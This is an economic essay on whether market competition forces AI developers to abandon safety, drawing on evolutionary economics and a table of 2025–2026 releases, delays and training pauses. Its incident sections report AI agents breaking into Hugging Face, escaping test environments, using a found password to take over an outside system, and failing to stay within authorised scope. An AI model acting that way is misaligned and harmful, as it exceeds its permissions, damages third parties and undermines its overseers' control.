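Anthropic's decision to keep building AI is poor evidence for either side, because Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". If stopping is infeasible, competition leaves him little choice, but if he continues because he thinks stopping is undesirable, he is doing what he wants. His worry about authoritarian states is itself an argument from competition. He also says Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI couldn't be built safely, but nobody can check that promise in advance.

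He now wants legislation that includes speed limits on AI systems improving themselves. This suggests he thinks a company acting alone can do more about safeguards than about the industry's pace. Anthropic's delay of about six weeks shows that a developer also has some choice over pace, though not much so far.

### "A rival would have done it anyway"

Developers can use this sentence to excuse a risky release, and it usually combines two excuses. The first is that holding back would have ruined the company. The second is that holding back would have made no difference. If developers have room for choice, the first excuse is in trouble:

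1. People are less to blame for harm that they could have avoided only at a ruinous cost.
2. The developer could have held back and kept its place among its rivals.
3. So the cost was not ruinous, and the developer can't use it as an excuse.

Strong competition alone wouldn't excuse developers' safety choices. *A choice and inevitability framework in strategic management*, by Tumidei, Alexiou and Bourne, matches the four combinations of choice and constraint to philosophers' positions on free will. Strong constraint combined with a lot of choice fits compatibilism, the view that an act can be both determined and free. A compatibilist can hold managers responsible for what they chose under pressure, as long as the choice was really theirs.

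However, showing that a company could have made a safer choice doesn't show that the resulting losses would have been acceptable. A company might survive a six-month delay after losing half its value and dismissing a third of its staff. Managers who refused to accept those losses had a choice, but most people would blame them less than managers who refused to wait a week. The losses have to be weighed against the harm the delay would prevent.

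Suppose extra tests cost $200 million and lower the chance of an accident from 2 percent to 1 percent, and the accident would cost outsiders $50 billion. The tests then prevent $500 million of expected harm, so a developer that could afford them has a poor excuse for skipping them. But if there is an 80 percent chance that a rival would cause the same harm anyway, the tests prevent only $100 million of expected harm, which is less than they cost. The rival's likely behavior then gives the developer some excuse for skipping the tests, even though it could easily have paid for them.

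The argument that a rival would do it anyway has force only if the rival would cause the same harm. A criminal who wants help with a computer virus needs just one willing model, so a rival's carelessness can make another developer's safeguards nearly useless. But if an AI system escapes its developer's control, a rival's careless system adds to that danger rather than replacing it. And if the rival would have released its model six months later, holding back would have given other people six more months to prepare. Many people also think that a shopkeeper who knowingly sells a murderer his weapon is to blame even if the shop next door would have sold it to him.

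A developer may also have limited its own room for choice through earlier decisions. Managers who borrow heavily and promise investors rapid growth may find two years later that they really can't afford a delay, but they chose to take on the debt and make the promises. Child's point that companies help to shape their surroundings also applies here, since a developer that lobbied against a rule binding all its rivals has little reason to complain that they weren't bound.

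## The view that selection removes differences over time

Managers can have a real choice about how careful to be and still have little influence on how careful their industry becomes, if customers and investors keep moving their money to less careful companies. People who hold this view expect developers to differ at any given moment, because selection requires variation. If every company were equally careful, which of them grew would make no difference to safety.

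*Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* warns that a snapshot of any industry can badly mislead researchers who treat it as the final state, because organisations take time to start up, fail and change. A better test of the view would be to follow the same developers for years and see whether the careful ones keep their market share.

### Survival without a plan

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the classic account of how markets select, the economist Armen Alchian argued that "maximise profits" is a useless rule for managers who can't foresee the results of their decisions. Any action might turn out in several ways, and the action with the highest average profit may also carry the greatest risk of ruin. But economists can do without the rule, because companies survive if they make profits and disappear if they make losses, whatever their managers were thinking.

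In one of his examples, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon everyone still moving is on that road. If the petrol then moves to a different road, the travellers stranded there can start again, and the traffic pattern changes although nobody has changed route.

Alchian applied the same reasoning to wages. Suppose wages rise and every employer says in a survey that he hasn't changed the size of his workforce. The companies that already used fewer workers per machine now have lower costs than their competitors and a better chance of surviving, so the industry ends up with fewer workers per machine. Similarly, every AI developer's chief executive could truthfully say that competition had never changed the company's safety policy, even as the industry became less careful.

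However, a company only has to do better than its actual competitors. If every leading developer tests its models for at least three months, a developer that tests for three months is at no disadvantage, even if one month would be more profitable. Blume and Easley (2007) point out in *Market Competition and Selection* that selection can work only on kinds of behaviour that somebody has tried.

Milton Friedman made a stronger claim than Alchian three years later, in the passage about businesses surviving on outside resources. He thought selection allowed economists to treat companies as if they maximised profits, even if managers acted from habit or by chance. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Friedman (1953) criticised researchers who asked managers for their reasons, comparing this to asking people in their eighties why they have lived so long. The comparison suggests that AI developers'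 explanations of their own success may also be unreliable.

Friedman didn't think the assumption of perfect competition suited every question. He expected it to predict how a cigarette tax would affect prices, but thought it would have failed to predict how cigarette companies responded to price controls in the Second World War. Costs rose while legal maximum prices stayed the same, so perfectly competitive firms would have cut production. The companies greatly increased it, probably to protect their market shares and brands. Similarly, assuming competition might work well for predicting the price of a chatbot but poorly for predicting how long its developer spends on safety tests.

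### Winter's objections

Sidney Winter examined Friedman's argument in his doctoral dissertation, *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). He built simple models of an evolving industry and found that Friedman's conclusion depended on several assumptions that Friedman hadn't mentioned, as he recalled in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016). Garcia Gojon (2023), in *Giving Marginal Analysis a More Realistic Footing*, lists three of Winter's objections: Friedman had overlooked the difference between actions and rules of action, he had not analysed how an industry changes over time, and unprofitable companies might be filtered out too slowly.

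The difference between actions and rules matters a good deal for safety. One developer might follow the rule "release when the tests are clean", and another the rule "release when a rival does". In an uneventful year, both could release on the same date, and customers would have no reason to prefer either company. The rules would lead to different actions only when a rival released early or a test went badly. If that seldom happened, a dangerous rule could survive for years without costing or earning the developer any money.

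Winter later worked with Richard Nelson on a model in which profit-maximisers do take over. Companies grow by reinvesting their earnings, all have access to the same technology, and prices stay fixed. Blume and Easley explain that under these assumptions, one kind of company is always the fittest. When prices respond to what companies do, the most profitable behaviour can change as the industry changes, and inefficient companies can even drive out efficient ones.

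Maximising profit can also make a company less likely to survive. Blume and Easley describe a model by Dutta and Radner in which a profit-maximising company pays its owners whatever it earns above a certain reserve. Because the reserve never grows beyond that level, a long enough run of losses will bankrupt the company. An owner who wants the company to last should keep more money in it. This financial caution is different from careful testing, but it shows that the most profitable policy can differ from the one most likely to keep a company in business.

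### How selection reaches a company

Selection can change an industry when companies close, grow at different rates, copy one another or replace their leaders. These processes work at different speeds and leave different evidence, though people often treat them as one.

Closure plays the largest part in population ecology, the study of how whole populations of organisations change. Michael Hannan and John Freeman launched the field with *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), in which they asked why there are so many kinds of organisation. They doubted that managers' ability to adapt was the main answer, because past investments, internal politics and established habits make organisations hard to change. They argued that a population changes largely because some kinds of organisation fail and others start up. In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), they added that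 selection itself produces this inertia. Customers and investors prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they do, which requires stable routines.

If Hannan and Freeman are right, a developer whose founders built it around caution will probably stay cautious until it succeeds or fails. But population ecologists usually study hundreds or thousands of organisations, and there are only about eight frontier developers. Suppose four of the eight are careful and four are not, care has no effect on survival, and two of them close. The chance that both are careful is 21 percent (4/8 × 3/7), and many people would conclude that caution had caused the closures.

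Unequal growth, as in the earlier example of two developers, doesn't require anyone to close.

Imitation can work much faster, because a company can change its policy in a week. Alchian thought managers copy successful companies mainly because they can't identify the best action themselves. Copying also protects them from blame, since a failed experiment looks inexcusable when everyone else was following the usual practice. Some managers copy badly and stumble on an improvement, which others then copy.

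New leaders can change a company just as quickly. If investors replace a cautious chief executive with a less cautious one, the company keeps its name, size and customers, so anyone who tracks only which companies survive will miss the change.

The full form of the Price equation separates these channels:

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

As before, *z* is a company's care and *w* is its growth factor. Δ*z* is the change in that company's care, and E means the average across companies. The covariance term measures the effect of closures and unequal growth, with *w* = 0 for a company that closes. The other term measures the effect of changes inside companies, including those from imitation and new leaders.

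In the earlier example, unequal growth lowered the two developers' average care by about 0.03 in a year. If the careful developer also appoints a new chief executive who cuts its score from 1 to 0.8, this modest change of policy lowers the average by another 0.09, more than three times the effect of a year's unequal growth.

### How fast shares change

Suppose that careful and fast developers start with equal shares and nobody changes policy. Let *r* be the careful type's growth factor divided by the fast type's. Each year the ratio of careful to fast business is multiplied by *r*, so after *t* years

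careful share = *r*<sup>*t*</sup>/(1 + *r*<sup>*t*</sup>).

If the careful type's relative growth is 10 percent lower each year, as in the earlier example, *r* is 0.9. After five years the ratio is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.59, so the careful share is 0.59/1.59, or about 37 percent. If relative growth is 50 percent lower each year, as when one developer stays the same size while the other doubles, the ratio after five years is 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.03, and the careful share is about 3 percent.

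Caution might also attract customers, in which case the same process removes the fast developers. If the two types start with equal shares and the ratio of careful to fast grows 10 percent a year, the ratio after five years is 1.1<sup>5</sup>, or about 1.61, and the careful type's share is about 62 percent.

| Relative growth of the careful type (*r*) | Share after 5 years | Share after 10 years | Time until its share is 10% |
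|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.1% | 3 years |
| 0.9 | 37% | 26% | 21 years |
| 0.99 | 49% | 47% | 219 years |
| 1.1 | 62% | 72% | never |
| 1.5 | 88% | 98% | never |

The pace of selection therefore depends heavily on *r*. A penalty of 50 percent would remove the differences within a few years, but a penalty of 1 percent would take centuries to do so, and nobody could detect it in a group of eight companies.

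The penalty also has to be stable. Suppose it is 10 percent for three years, and then an accident frightens customers so much that careful developers grow 10 percent faster than their rivals for two years. After those five years, the careful developers' share is 47 percent, almost unchanged.

The penalty may also depend on how common careful developers are. If careful AI becomes scarce, the customers who want it may pay more for it. Suppose *r* is 0.9 when careful developers have half the market and rises by 0.04 for every ten percentage points they lose. Their share then settles at 25 percent, where both types grow equally fast. In this case, selection makes the industry less careful without removing the difference between the types.

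For selection to remove careful companies, safety practices also have to persist inside each company. Otherwise, other companies keep becoming careful. Suppose *r* is 0.9 and, every year, companies with 5 percent of each type's business switch to the other policy. The careful share falls to about 30 percent and stays there. Even at an *r* of 0.5, it stays at about 9 percent.

There are reasons to expect some differences to persist. Nelson and Winter (2002), in *Evolutionary Theorizing in Economics*, describe company behaviour as governed by skills and routines, which are shaped by learning and selection. Levinthal (2012), discussing Winter's work, explains that a routine can exist in a large company even if nobody understands the whole of it, because each person only has to know their own job and what to expect from the others. A testing procedure could therefore outlast the person who designed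 it. It would be less likely to survive if most of the testing team left at once, or if a new chief executive ordered a release before the tests had finished.

### What happens in ordinary industries

Companies in the same industry differ widely in productivity, whereas they should be about equally productive if competition quickly removed costly differences. Chad Syverson reviewed the evidence in *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) and found that in a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same measured inputs as a plant at the 10th percentile.

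These gaps also last. On the estimates Syverson cites, a plant ahead of its industry in one year keeps, on average, 60 to 80 percent of its lead the next year. At that rate, it would keep 8 to 33 percent after five years. Individual plants therefore drift back towards the average, but differences across the industry remain because other plants pull ahead or fall behind.

Selection seems to work in the expected direction, but slowly. Less productive plants are more likely to close, yet many stay open for years even though low productivity raises costs directly. The effect of safety practices on profit is less certain, so differences in safety could last at least as long.

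Syverson's earlier study of ready-mixed concrete offers the determinist more support. Concrete is expensive to transport, so plants compete mostly with others nearby. In areas with many plants close together, where builders could easily switch suppliers, he found fewer very unproductive plants and smaller differences in productivity. A software company can often change its AI supplier more easily than a builder can bring in concrete from another city, which suggests that selection could be faster among AI developers than in most manufacturing.

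Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen found a similar effect of competition on management. For *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007), interviewers scored 18 practices at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Higher-scoring companies tended to be more productive and more profitable, and were more likely to survive. Badly managed companies were more common where competition was weak and among family companies that passed control to the eldest son. Bloom and Van Reenen calculated that competition and family ownership together accounted for about half of the tail of badly managed companies.

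This supports the idea that strong competition reduces differences between companies, though it doesn't show how. Badly managed companies may have closed, or their managers may have worked harder because they feared closure. The result for family companies suggests that secure control can protect a practice from competition, much as a founder's control can.

However, bad management harms the company that practises it. The study gives no reason to think that competition would also remove practices that help a company or don't affect its profits. A determinist still has to show that care harms the company that takes it, which is more plausible when the care protects strangers than when it protects customers.

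Selection can also leave weak companies in place for a long time. *Evolutionary Logics* describes models by Carroll and Harrison in which competition among organisations took very long to reach a steady state and weaker strategies often survived if they had gained an early foothold. It also describes Barnett's finding that large organisations can survive despite being weak competitors, which he attributes to institutional advantages that protect them. Several frontier developers are large or belong to large companies, so their survival may show little about whether their safety policies are good for business.

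### Learning only from the survivors

A company can also survive for a long time by luck. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who lost the first toss draws level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. Alchian concludes that a company's survival for a century proves nothing about the wisdom of its decisions unless we know how many companies started and what risks they took.

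Jerker Denrell's *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) shows how managers who copy successful companies can be misled. Risky practices tend to produce both great successes and complete failures. Managers mostly see the companies that survived (survivorship bias), so a risky practice can seem to improve performance even if, on average, it has no effect or does harm.

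Suppose there are ten careful and ten fast developers, each worth $1 billion. After five years, every careful developer is worth $2 billion. Three fast developers are worth $5 billion each, and the other seven have failed and are worth nothing.

| | Careful | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Companies at the start | 10 | 10 |
| Companies that survive | 10 | 3 |
| Average value of the survivors | $2 billion | $5 billion |
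| Average value of all that started | $2 billion | $1.5 billion |

If a careful developer had been fast from the start, it would have had a 70 percent chance of failing and a lower value on average. A manager who looks only at the 13 survivors may conclude that speed raises a developer's value, because the fast survivors are worth two and a half times as much as the careful ones.

In this example, selection through closures and growth favours careful developers, but selection through imitation favours fast ones. Careful developers make up 10 of the 13 survivors, and their share of the total value rises from 50 to 57 percent. However, the three most valuable companies are all fast. If managers copy those three, the industry could become less careful even though carelessness was a bad bet for the companies that tried it.

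Managers who knew about the failures could still copy the wrong companies. *Evolutionary Logics* introduces a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which a company's performance depends on skill and luck. If luck carries over from one year to the next and is sometimes extreme, the best performers increasingly tend to be the luckiest companies, and selection can work against the most skilled ones.

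Denrell's result is about risk, and extreme caution can also be commercially risky. A developer might risk its whole business on customers' willingness to wait for a safer model. If most such developers failed and one became very successful, managers who studied only the survivors would overestimate how profitable caution is.

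## Differences in releases and pauses, and what restraint cost

The record from 2025 and 2026 is too short to show whether careful developers keep their market share, but it includes many dated decisions to release a model, restrict one or stop training one. In the table, "incident first" means that an AI system had already caused problems in the real world, not just that someone worried it might.

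| Date | Developer | Decision | Stated reason | Incident first? | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek | Released R1 with open weights | Wider access | No | None known |
| Feb 2025 | Anthropic | Held Claude 3.7 Sonnet back for almost a week | Possible help with bioweapons | No | A few days |
| Jul 2025 | xAI | Released Grok 4 without a system card | Unclear | Yes, antisemitic posts by Grok | None known |
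| Dec 2025 | Mistral | Released Mistral Large 3 with open weights | Wider access | No | None known |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic | Refused the Pentagon two uses of Claude | Surveillance and autonomous weapons | No | Government business, amount unknown |
| Apr 2026 | Anthropic | Limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners | Risk of cyberattacks | No | About four months' wait |
| Aug 2026 | Meta | Released Muse Glimmer with open weights | Wider access | No | None known |
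| Aug 2026 | OpenAI | Paused some training for two weeks | Stronger safeguards | Yes, the attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks of that training |
| Aug 2026 | Anthropic | Suspended some cyber tests and riskier training | Models had reached outside systems | Yes | Not published |
| Sep 2026 | Meta | Said it had delayed a Muse model | Safety and security | Unclear | Not published |
| Sep 2026 | OpenAI | Paused more training and tool use | An agent had got round internet limits | Yes | Not published |
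| Sep 2026 | OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | It did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Failed internal tests | A release planned for October |
| About 1 Oct 2026 | Google | Limited Gemini 4 Argon to selected organisations | Its capability | No | Not published |
| 18 Nov 2026 | Google | Released Gemini 4 Neon | Faster, cheaper frontier-level work | No | None known |
| 30 Nov 2026 | Anthropic | Announced a delay to pretraining and a 14-day wait before using new models in capability research | A higher standard of safety | No, according to Anthropic | At least six weeks |

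The companies themselves supplied most of the stated reasons. The cost column contains little information because developers rarely publish what a delay cost them, and nobody can count the sales an unreleased product would have made.

Only the open-weight releases cannot be reversed. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card but published one about six weeks later. Meta is hard to classify because it released the weights of Muse Glimmer in August 2026, but in September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

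### Pauses that followed an incident

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause lasted two weeks, and the company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

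In September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after a security incident, though reports differ on which one. Lotz reported that one of the models had got around OpenAI's security and reached the internet, while the Associated Press linked the delay to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

Anthropic had a similar experience. Four of its models got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, which drew on the company's stock market prospectus. Someone had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet. When one model couldn't complete a task, it found a stored password and used it to take control of another organisation's system. Anthropic then suspended some of its cybersecurity evaluations and paused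 its riskier reinforcement learning.

Pauses like these are weak evidence of how much choice a company has. A developer whose agents are attacking strangers' computers has to worry about lawsuits and regulators, so even a careless one would probably stop for a while. The pauses would be better evidence if a rival had carried on after a similar incident. The closest case is xAI, which released Grok 4 the day after an earlier version of Grok had posted antisemitic messages. But offensive posts are less serious than a break-in, and xAI could present the new model as an improvement.

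OpenAI had more choice over GPT-6.1 Astra. It dropped the planned release because of its own internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), so it could have released the model despite the results. But the news came about a week after the September incident, when another failure would have looked very bad.

The summer's break-in and pause did no visible damage to OpenAI's sales in Vercel's spending data. Vercel, a software company, runs a gateway through which programmers buy access to many developers' models, and it publishes what they spend. GPT-6 Astra joined the gateway on 3 September and accounted for 7.7 percent of all spending in its first 12 days, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out two days earlier at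 the same price, accounted for 3.7 percent.

### Delays chosen in advance

In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to come out, might help people make biological weapons. He was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, and rivals were hurrying to launch their own models. He ordered more tests anyway, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which retells a Bloomberg report. After almost a week the testers concluded that the model was less powerful than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei called the decision painful even though the delay was short, so the pressure to release must have been considerable.

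Anthropic made a much larger sacrifice by withholding Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it published test results for the model but didn't offer it to the public. Mythos scored 77.8 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, against 57.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026). Anthropic said the model was too good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software to release publicly. Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* reported that Anthropic gave access to roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, so that they could repair their own systems first.

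Meta released Muse Spark the next day, but that doesn't show what Meta would have done with a model like Mythos. Muse Spark ranked fourth on a composite index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind models that were already on sale, so releasing it was a much easier decision than releasing Mythos would have been.

According to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), Amodei later defended the wait by saying that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months. He thought Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post that quotes him from X. Nobody outside the company can check how long the lead was or how much of it Anthropic lost.

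Anthropic may also have lost less by waiting than it seems, because it was short of computing power and couldn't properly serve its existing customers even without selling them a bigger model. R&D World notes that the company had just stopped subscribers from using their plans with certain outside software, and that its chatbot had been up only 98.73 percent of the time over 90 days, or about 27 hours of outages.

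The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, however, argues in *Claude Mythos*, published in his newsletter, that the danger was real. Anthropic had shown many of the bugs that Mythos found, and the world's largest technology companies, which would have quickly noticed a bluff, had joined in repairing them. Both explanations can be true, in which case Anthropic would have given up less by taking a sensible precaution because computing power was scarce.

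The Mythos case is weak evidence against competitive determinism, because the race model predicts that a developer with a long lead will be careful. Anthropic's delay in November, when its rivals were closer, is harder for a determinist to explain.

### Anthropic and Google in November 2026

The delay moves the start of pretraining from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei says no incident prompted the delay and that he will extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress by then. Anthropic is using the time to improve its security and its work on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend. Mathur reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety projects and more than 100 others are following. The company has also set up restricted computing clusters and says it has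 fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

Anthropic is continuing smaller experiments, which will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slightly slow the rate at which AI systems improve their successors. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. If Anthropic finished such a model every ten weeks, its capability researchers would be without the newest model a fifth of the time, though they could still use the previous one. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants a law that would initially require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

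Google released Gemini 4 Neon 12 days before Anthropic's announcement. It was the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. Google said Neon was nearly as capable as larger models but faster and cheaper, and that it ranked third overall on the Artificial Analysis index. Google also said Neon's protections against severe misuse matched those of Gemini 4 Carbon.

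Anthropic put off training a future model, and Google began selling a finished one. These decisions concern different stages of the work, so they don't show that one company was slowing down while the other was speeding up. Anthropic was selling finished models too, and had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, nine days before Neon. Google hasn't said whether it has ever put off training a model for safety reasons, so nobody outside the company can compare the two on that point.

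Google was also restricting access to some models. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Neon* describes Argon as the most powerful Gemini 4 model and says that only a limited number of organisations can use it, through Google's Fairwind Program. A cybersecurity version of Neon has the same restriction. The Free Press Journal says that Neon replaces Argon, so Argon's present status is unclear. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Both companies were therefore selling some models and restricting others, but as far as outsiders can tell, only Anthropic also postponed training.

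Tech Trenches doubts even that much. It notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, that Anthropic alone decides when it has done enough, and that Anthropic hasn't said anyone will check the 14-day wait. These are fair complaints, but Tech Trenches concedes that in October Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus. A false statement there could have serious legal consequences, so the company probably did move the date.

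The prospectus makes the delay look less selfless. In it, Anthropic told investors that it wanted to protect its weights and intellectual property from theft. Stolen weights could be dangerous, but any company would want to protect its most valuable property, so part of the six-week delay would have made sense even for a developer that cared only about money.

Anthropic also sounded more like a determinist when it addressed investors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, on thezvi, interprets the company's position as follows: most of the slowdown Amodei had called for in September would have to involve the whole industry, and Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to speed up its own research. Anthropic kept one September promise, to admit outside evaluators, without waiting for other companies, and Altman said OpenAI would match it, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges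 AI companies to slow model development*.

The six-week delay is also small relative to the recent speedup in AI development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At twice the old speed, the remaining 46 weeks of a year would bring as much progress as 92 weeks did before. Because the delay affects only pretraining, Anthropic will probably lose less than six weeks of progress.

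### Did customers move to Google?

Reports after Neon's launch suggested that caution was hurting Anthropic's business. On one Sunday, users of OpenRouter, a marketplace for several hundred AI models, spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in 2026, according to Zonebourse's *Google bouscule la domination d'Anthropic dans l'IA* (2026). A month earlier, Google had received only about a quarter of the two companies' combined total. That is a large change, but the figure showing Google ahead covers only one day on one marketplace.

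Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave broader figures on 5 December. He said Neon had processed more than 100 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text in which developers measure use, in about two weeks, reaching that total 50 percent faster than any earlier Google model. He also said that subscriptions to Google's most expensive AI plan had more than doubled since the launch of Gemini 4. He gave no revenue or number of subscribers, and unwire.hk's *Google 稱 Gemini 4 Neon API 用量破 100 兆 tokens 達標快 50%* (2026) points out that nobody has verified his claims.

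His figure does show how small OpenRouter is. The whole marketplace handled 47.1 trillion tokens in one week of June, according to NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax*. In two weeks, Neon alone handled about as many tokens on Google's own service as all the models on OpenRouter did in two weeks of June.

Large companies had not moved in the same way. Zonebourse cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic receives 55 percent of business spending on AI model APIs, and Google 9 percent.

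Google probably gained users, but the training delay can hardly be the reason, because a model that Anthropic would have begun pretraining in November would not have been on sale in early December. Neon's price is a better explanation. The model costs 25 percent less than Claude Opus 5.5, and Artificial Analysis found that it did coding tasks about as well as Anthropic's leading models at roughly half the cost, according to HeadTopics' *「Gemini 4 Neon」が好調なGoogleがAIモデルへの支出額でAnthropicを抜きOpenRouterで首位に* (2026). Anthropic's pause on general releases may also have driven away some customers, but nobody has separated that effect from the effect of Neon's lower price. Any loss from postponing the training will appear in 2027.

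In Vercel's figures, which cover a longer period, Anthropic took at least 61 percent of spending on the gateway in every month from December 2025 to August 2026, including the months when it was holding Mythos back. In July it took 65.1 percent of the spending with 30 percent of the tokens, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI'* (2026). Those shares imply that its tokens cost about 4.4 times as much as everyone else's. Customers who pay that much are clearly not leaving because of Anthropic's caution, though they may be paying for good models without thinking about caution.

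Open-weight models were growing much faster by volume. TechCentral.ie reports that they processed 13 percent of the gateway's tokens in April and 56 percent in August, but took only 14 percent of the spending. Anthropic, which keeps its weights closed, was comfortably ahead by spending, while open-weight models, which cannot be recalled once released, were taking over by token volume. The choice of measure matters a great deal to anyone who thinks that selection will decide how safe AI is, because money pays for the next model, but the harm that a model can do depends more on how widely people use it.

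### The dispute with the Pentagon

Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on a lasting restriction against mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The government responded by telling federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and labelling the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors.

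Anthropic sued. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction (a temporary block while the case continues), according to thezvi in *AI #162*. She delayed its effect for seven days so that the government could appeal. Relations seem to have improved by June, when NDTV Profit reported in a headline that Trump no longer saw Anthropic as a national security threat.

The direct loss was small, since Anthropic's 2025 contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, a little over 1 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The indirect loss could have been much larger if contractors had dropped Claude to protect their own government work. Vercel's figures show no sign of a broader loss of customers, since Anthropic's share of spending stayed above 60 percent throughout the dispute, but military contractors may not buy their AI through Vercel.

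This is good evidence that a developer can refuse a powerful customer and keep its commercial business, but weaker evidence about what refusing would have cost without a judge's help. If the courts had let all the government's measures stand, other companies might have concluded that they couldn't afford to refuse.

### What restraint has cost Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the quarter before. Mowshowitz considers that growth slow by the company's standards. He attributes it to disappointing models, strong competition from GPT-6 Astra, customers' complaints about data retention and possibly a seasonal dip. He doesn't mention any delay for safety.

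For a pessimistic estimate of what the November delay cost, suppose it pushed back all of Anthropic's growth by six weeks. At 45 percent a quarter, revenue grows by about 19 percent in six weeks, so Anthropic would from then on earn about 16 percent less than it would have without the delay. On a quarter like the third, that is roughly $2.7 billion. The true cost is probably much lower because Anthropic can keep selling and improving its existing models.

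Anthropic could afford such a loss for some time. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion and its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at positive $3.9 billion. He attributes its huge reported loss mainly to its rising value, which increased the accounting cost of some notes. But Anthropic has also committed to about $800 billion of computing power, and it can't meet those commitments without much more growth.

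Anthropic's share price is little help in measuring what the delay cost. The company was worth $2 trillion on its first day of trading and about $1.3 trillion by the end of November, but AI shares fell more widely over that period. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy them that day because a widely used index was adding the company. Investors also knew from the prospectus that a delay was under way, so the share price may have reflected it from the start.

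Some precautions cost money for as long as they are in place. In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help a novice make a biological weapon. It released the model anyway, with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models had, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*. Those safeguards include classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous answers. For some models, classifiers account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running the model, according to Amodei in Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.'s Direst Risks* (2026).

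Observer puts Anthropic's projected 2025 revenue at $4.5 billion and its gross margin at 40 percent, which implies a cost of $2.7 billion for providing its services. If classifiers had accounted for 5 percent of that cost, they would have cost $135 million, or 3 percent of revenue. In the race model, such a safeguard has a small *k* because it reduces a developer's competitive strength only slightly. A rival that dropped it could cut its prices by about 3 percent, much less than the 25 percent by which Neon undercuts Opus 5.5.

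Amodei says Anthropic has turned away companies under Chinese control, which is another lasting restriction. This has presumably cost it some revenue, but there is no public figure for how much.

The most expensive delay on record came earlier, in the summer of 2022, when Anthropic had about 50 employees and a chatbot more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. He held it back for more safety tests, partly because he didn't want to start a race. OpenAI started one about three months later by launching ChatGPT. The decision to wait probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. Amodei put the whole delay at about six months in an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

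Yet by March 2024 Anthropic had a model that was, by some measures, the most capable on the market. The young company had given up a very valuable opportunity and still reached the frontier within two years. This is the strongest evidence that developers can wait and remain competitive, but it is only one case, and the company went on to raise more than $7 billion. A startup that waited six months in 2022 and then ran out of money would be missing from comparisons of frontier developers.

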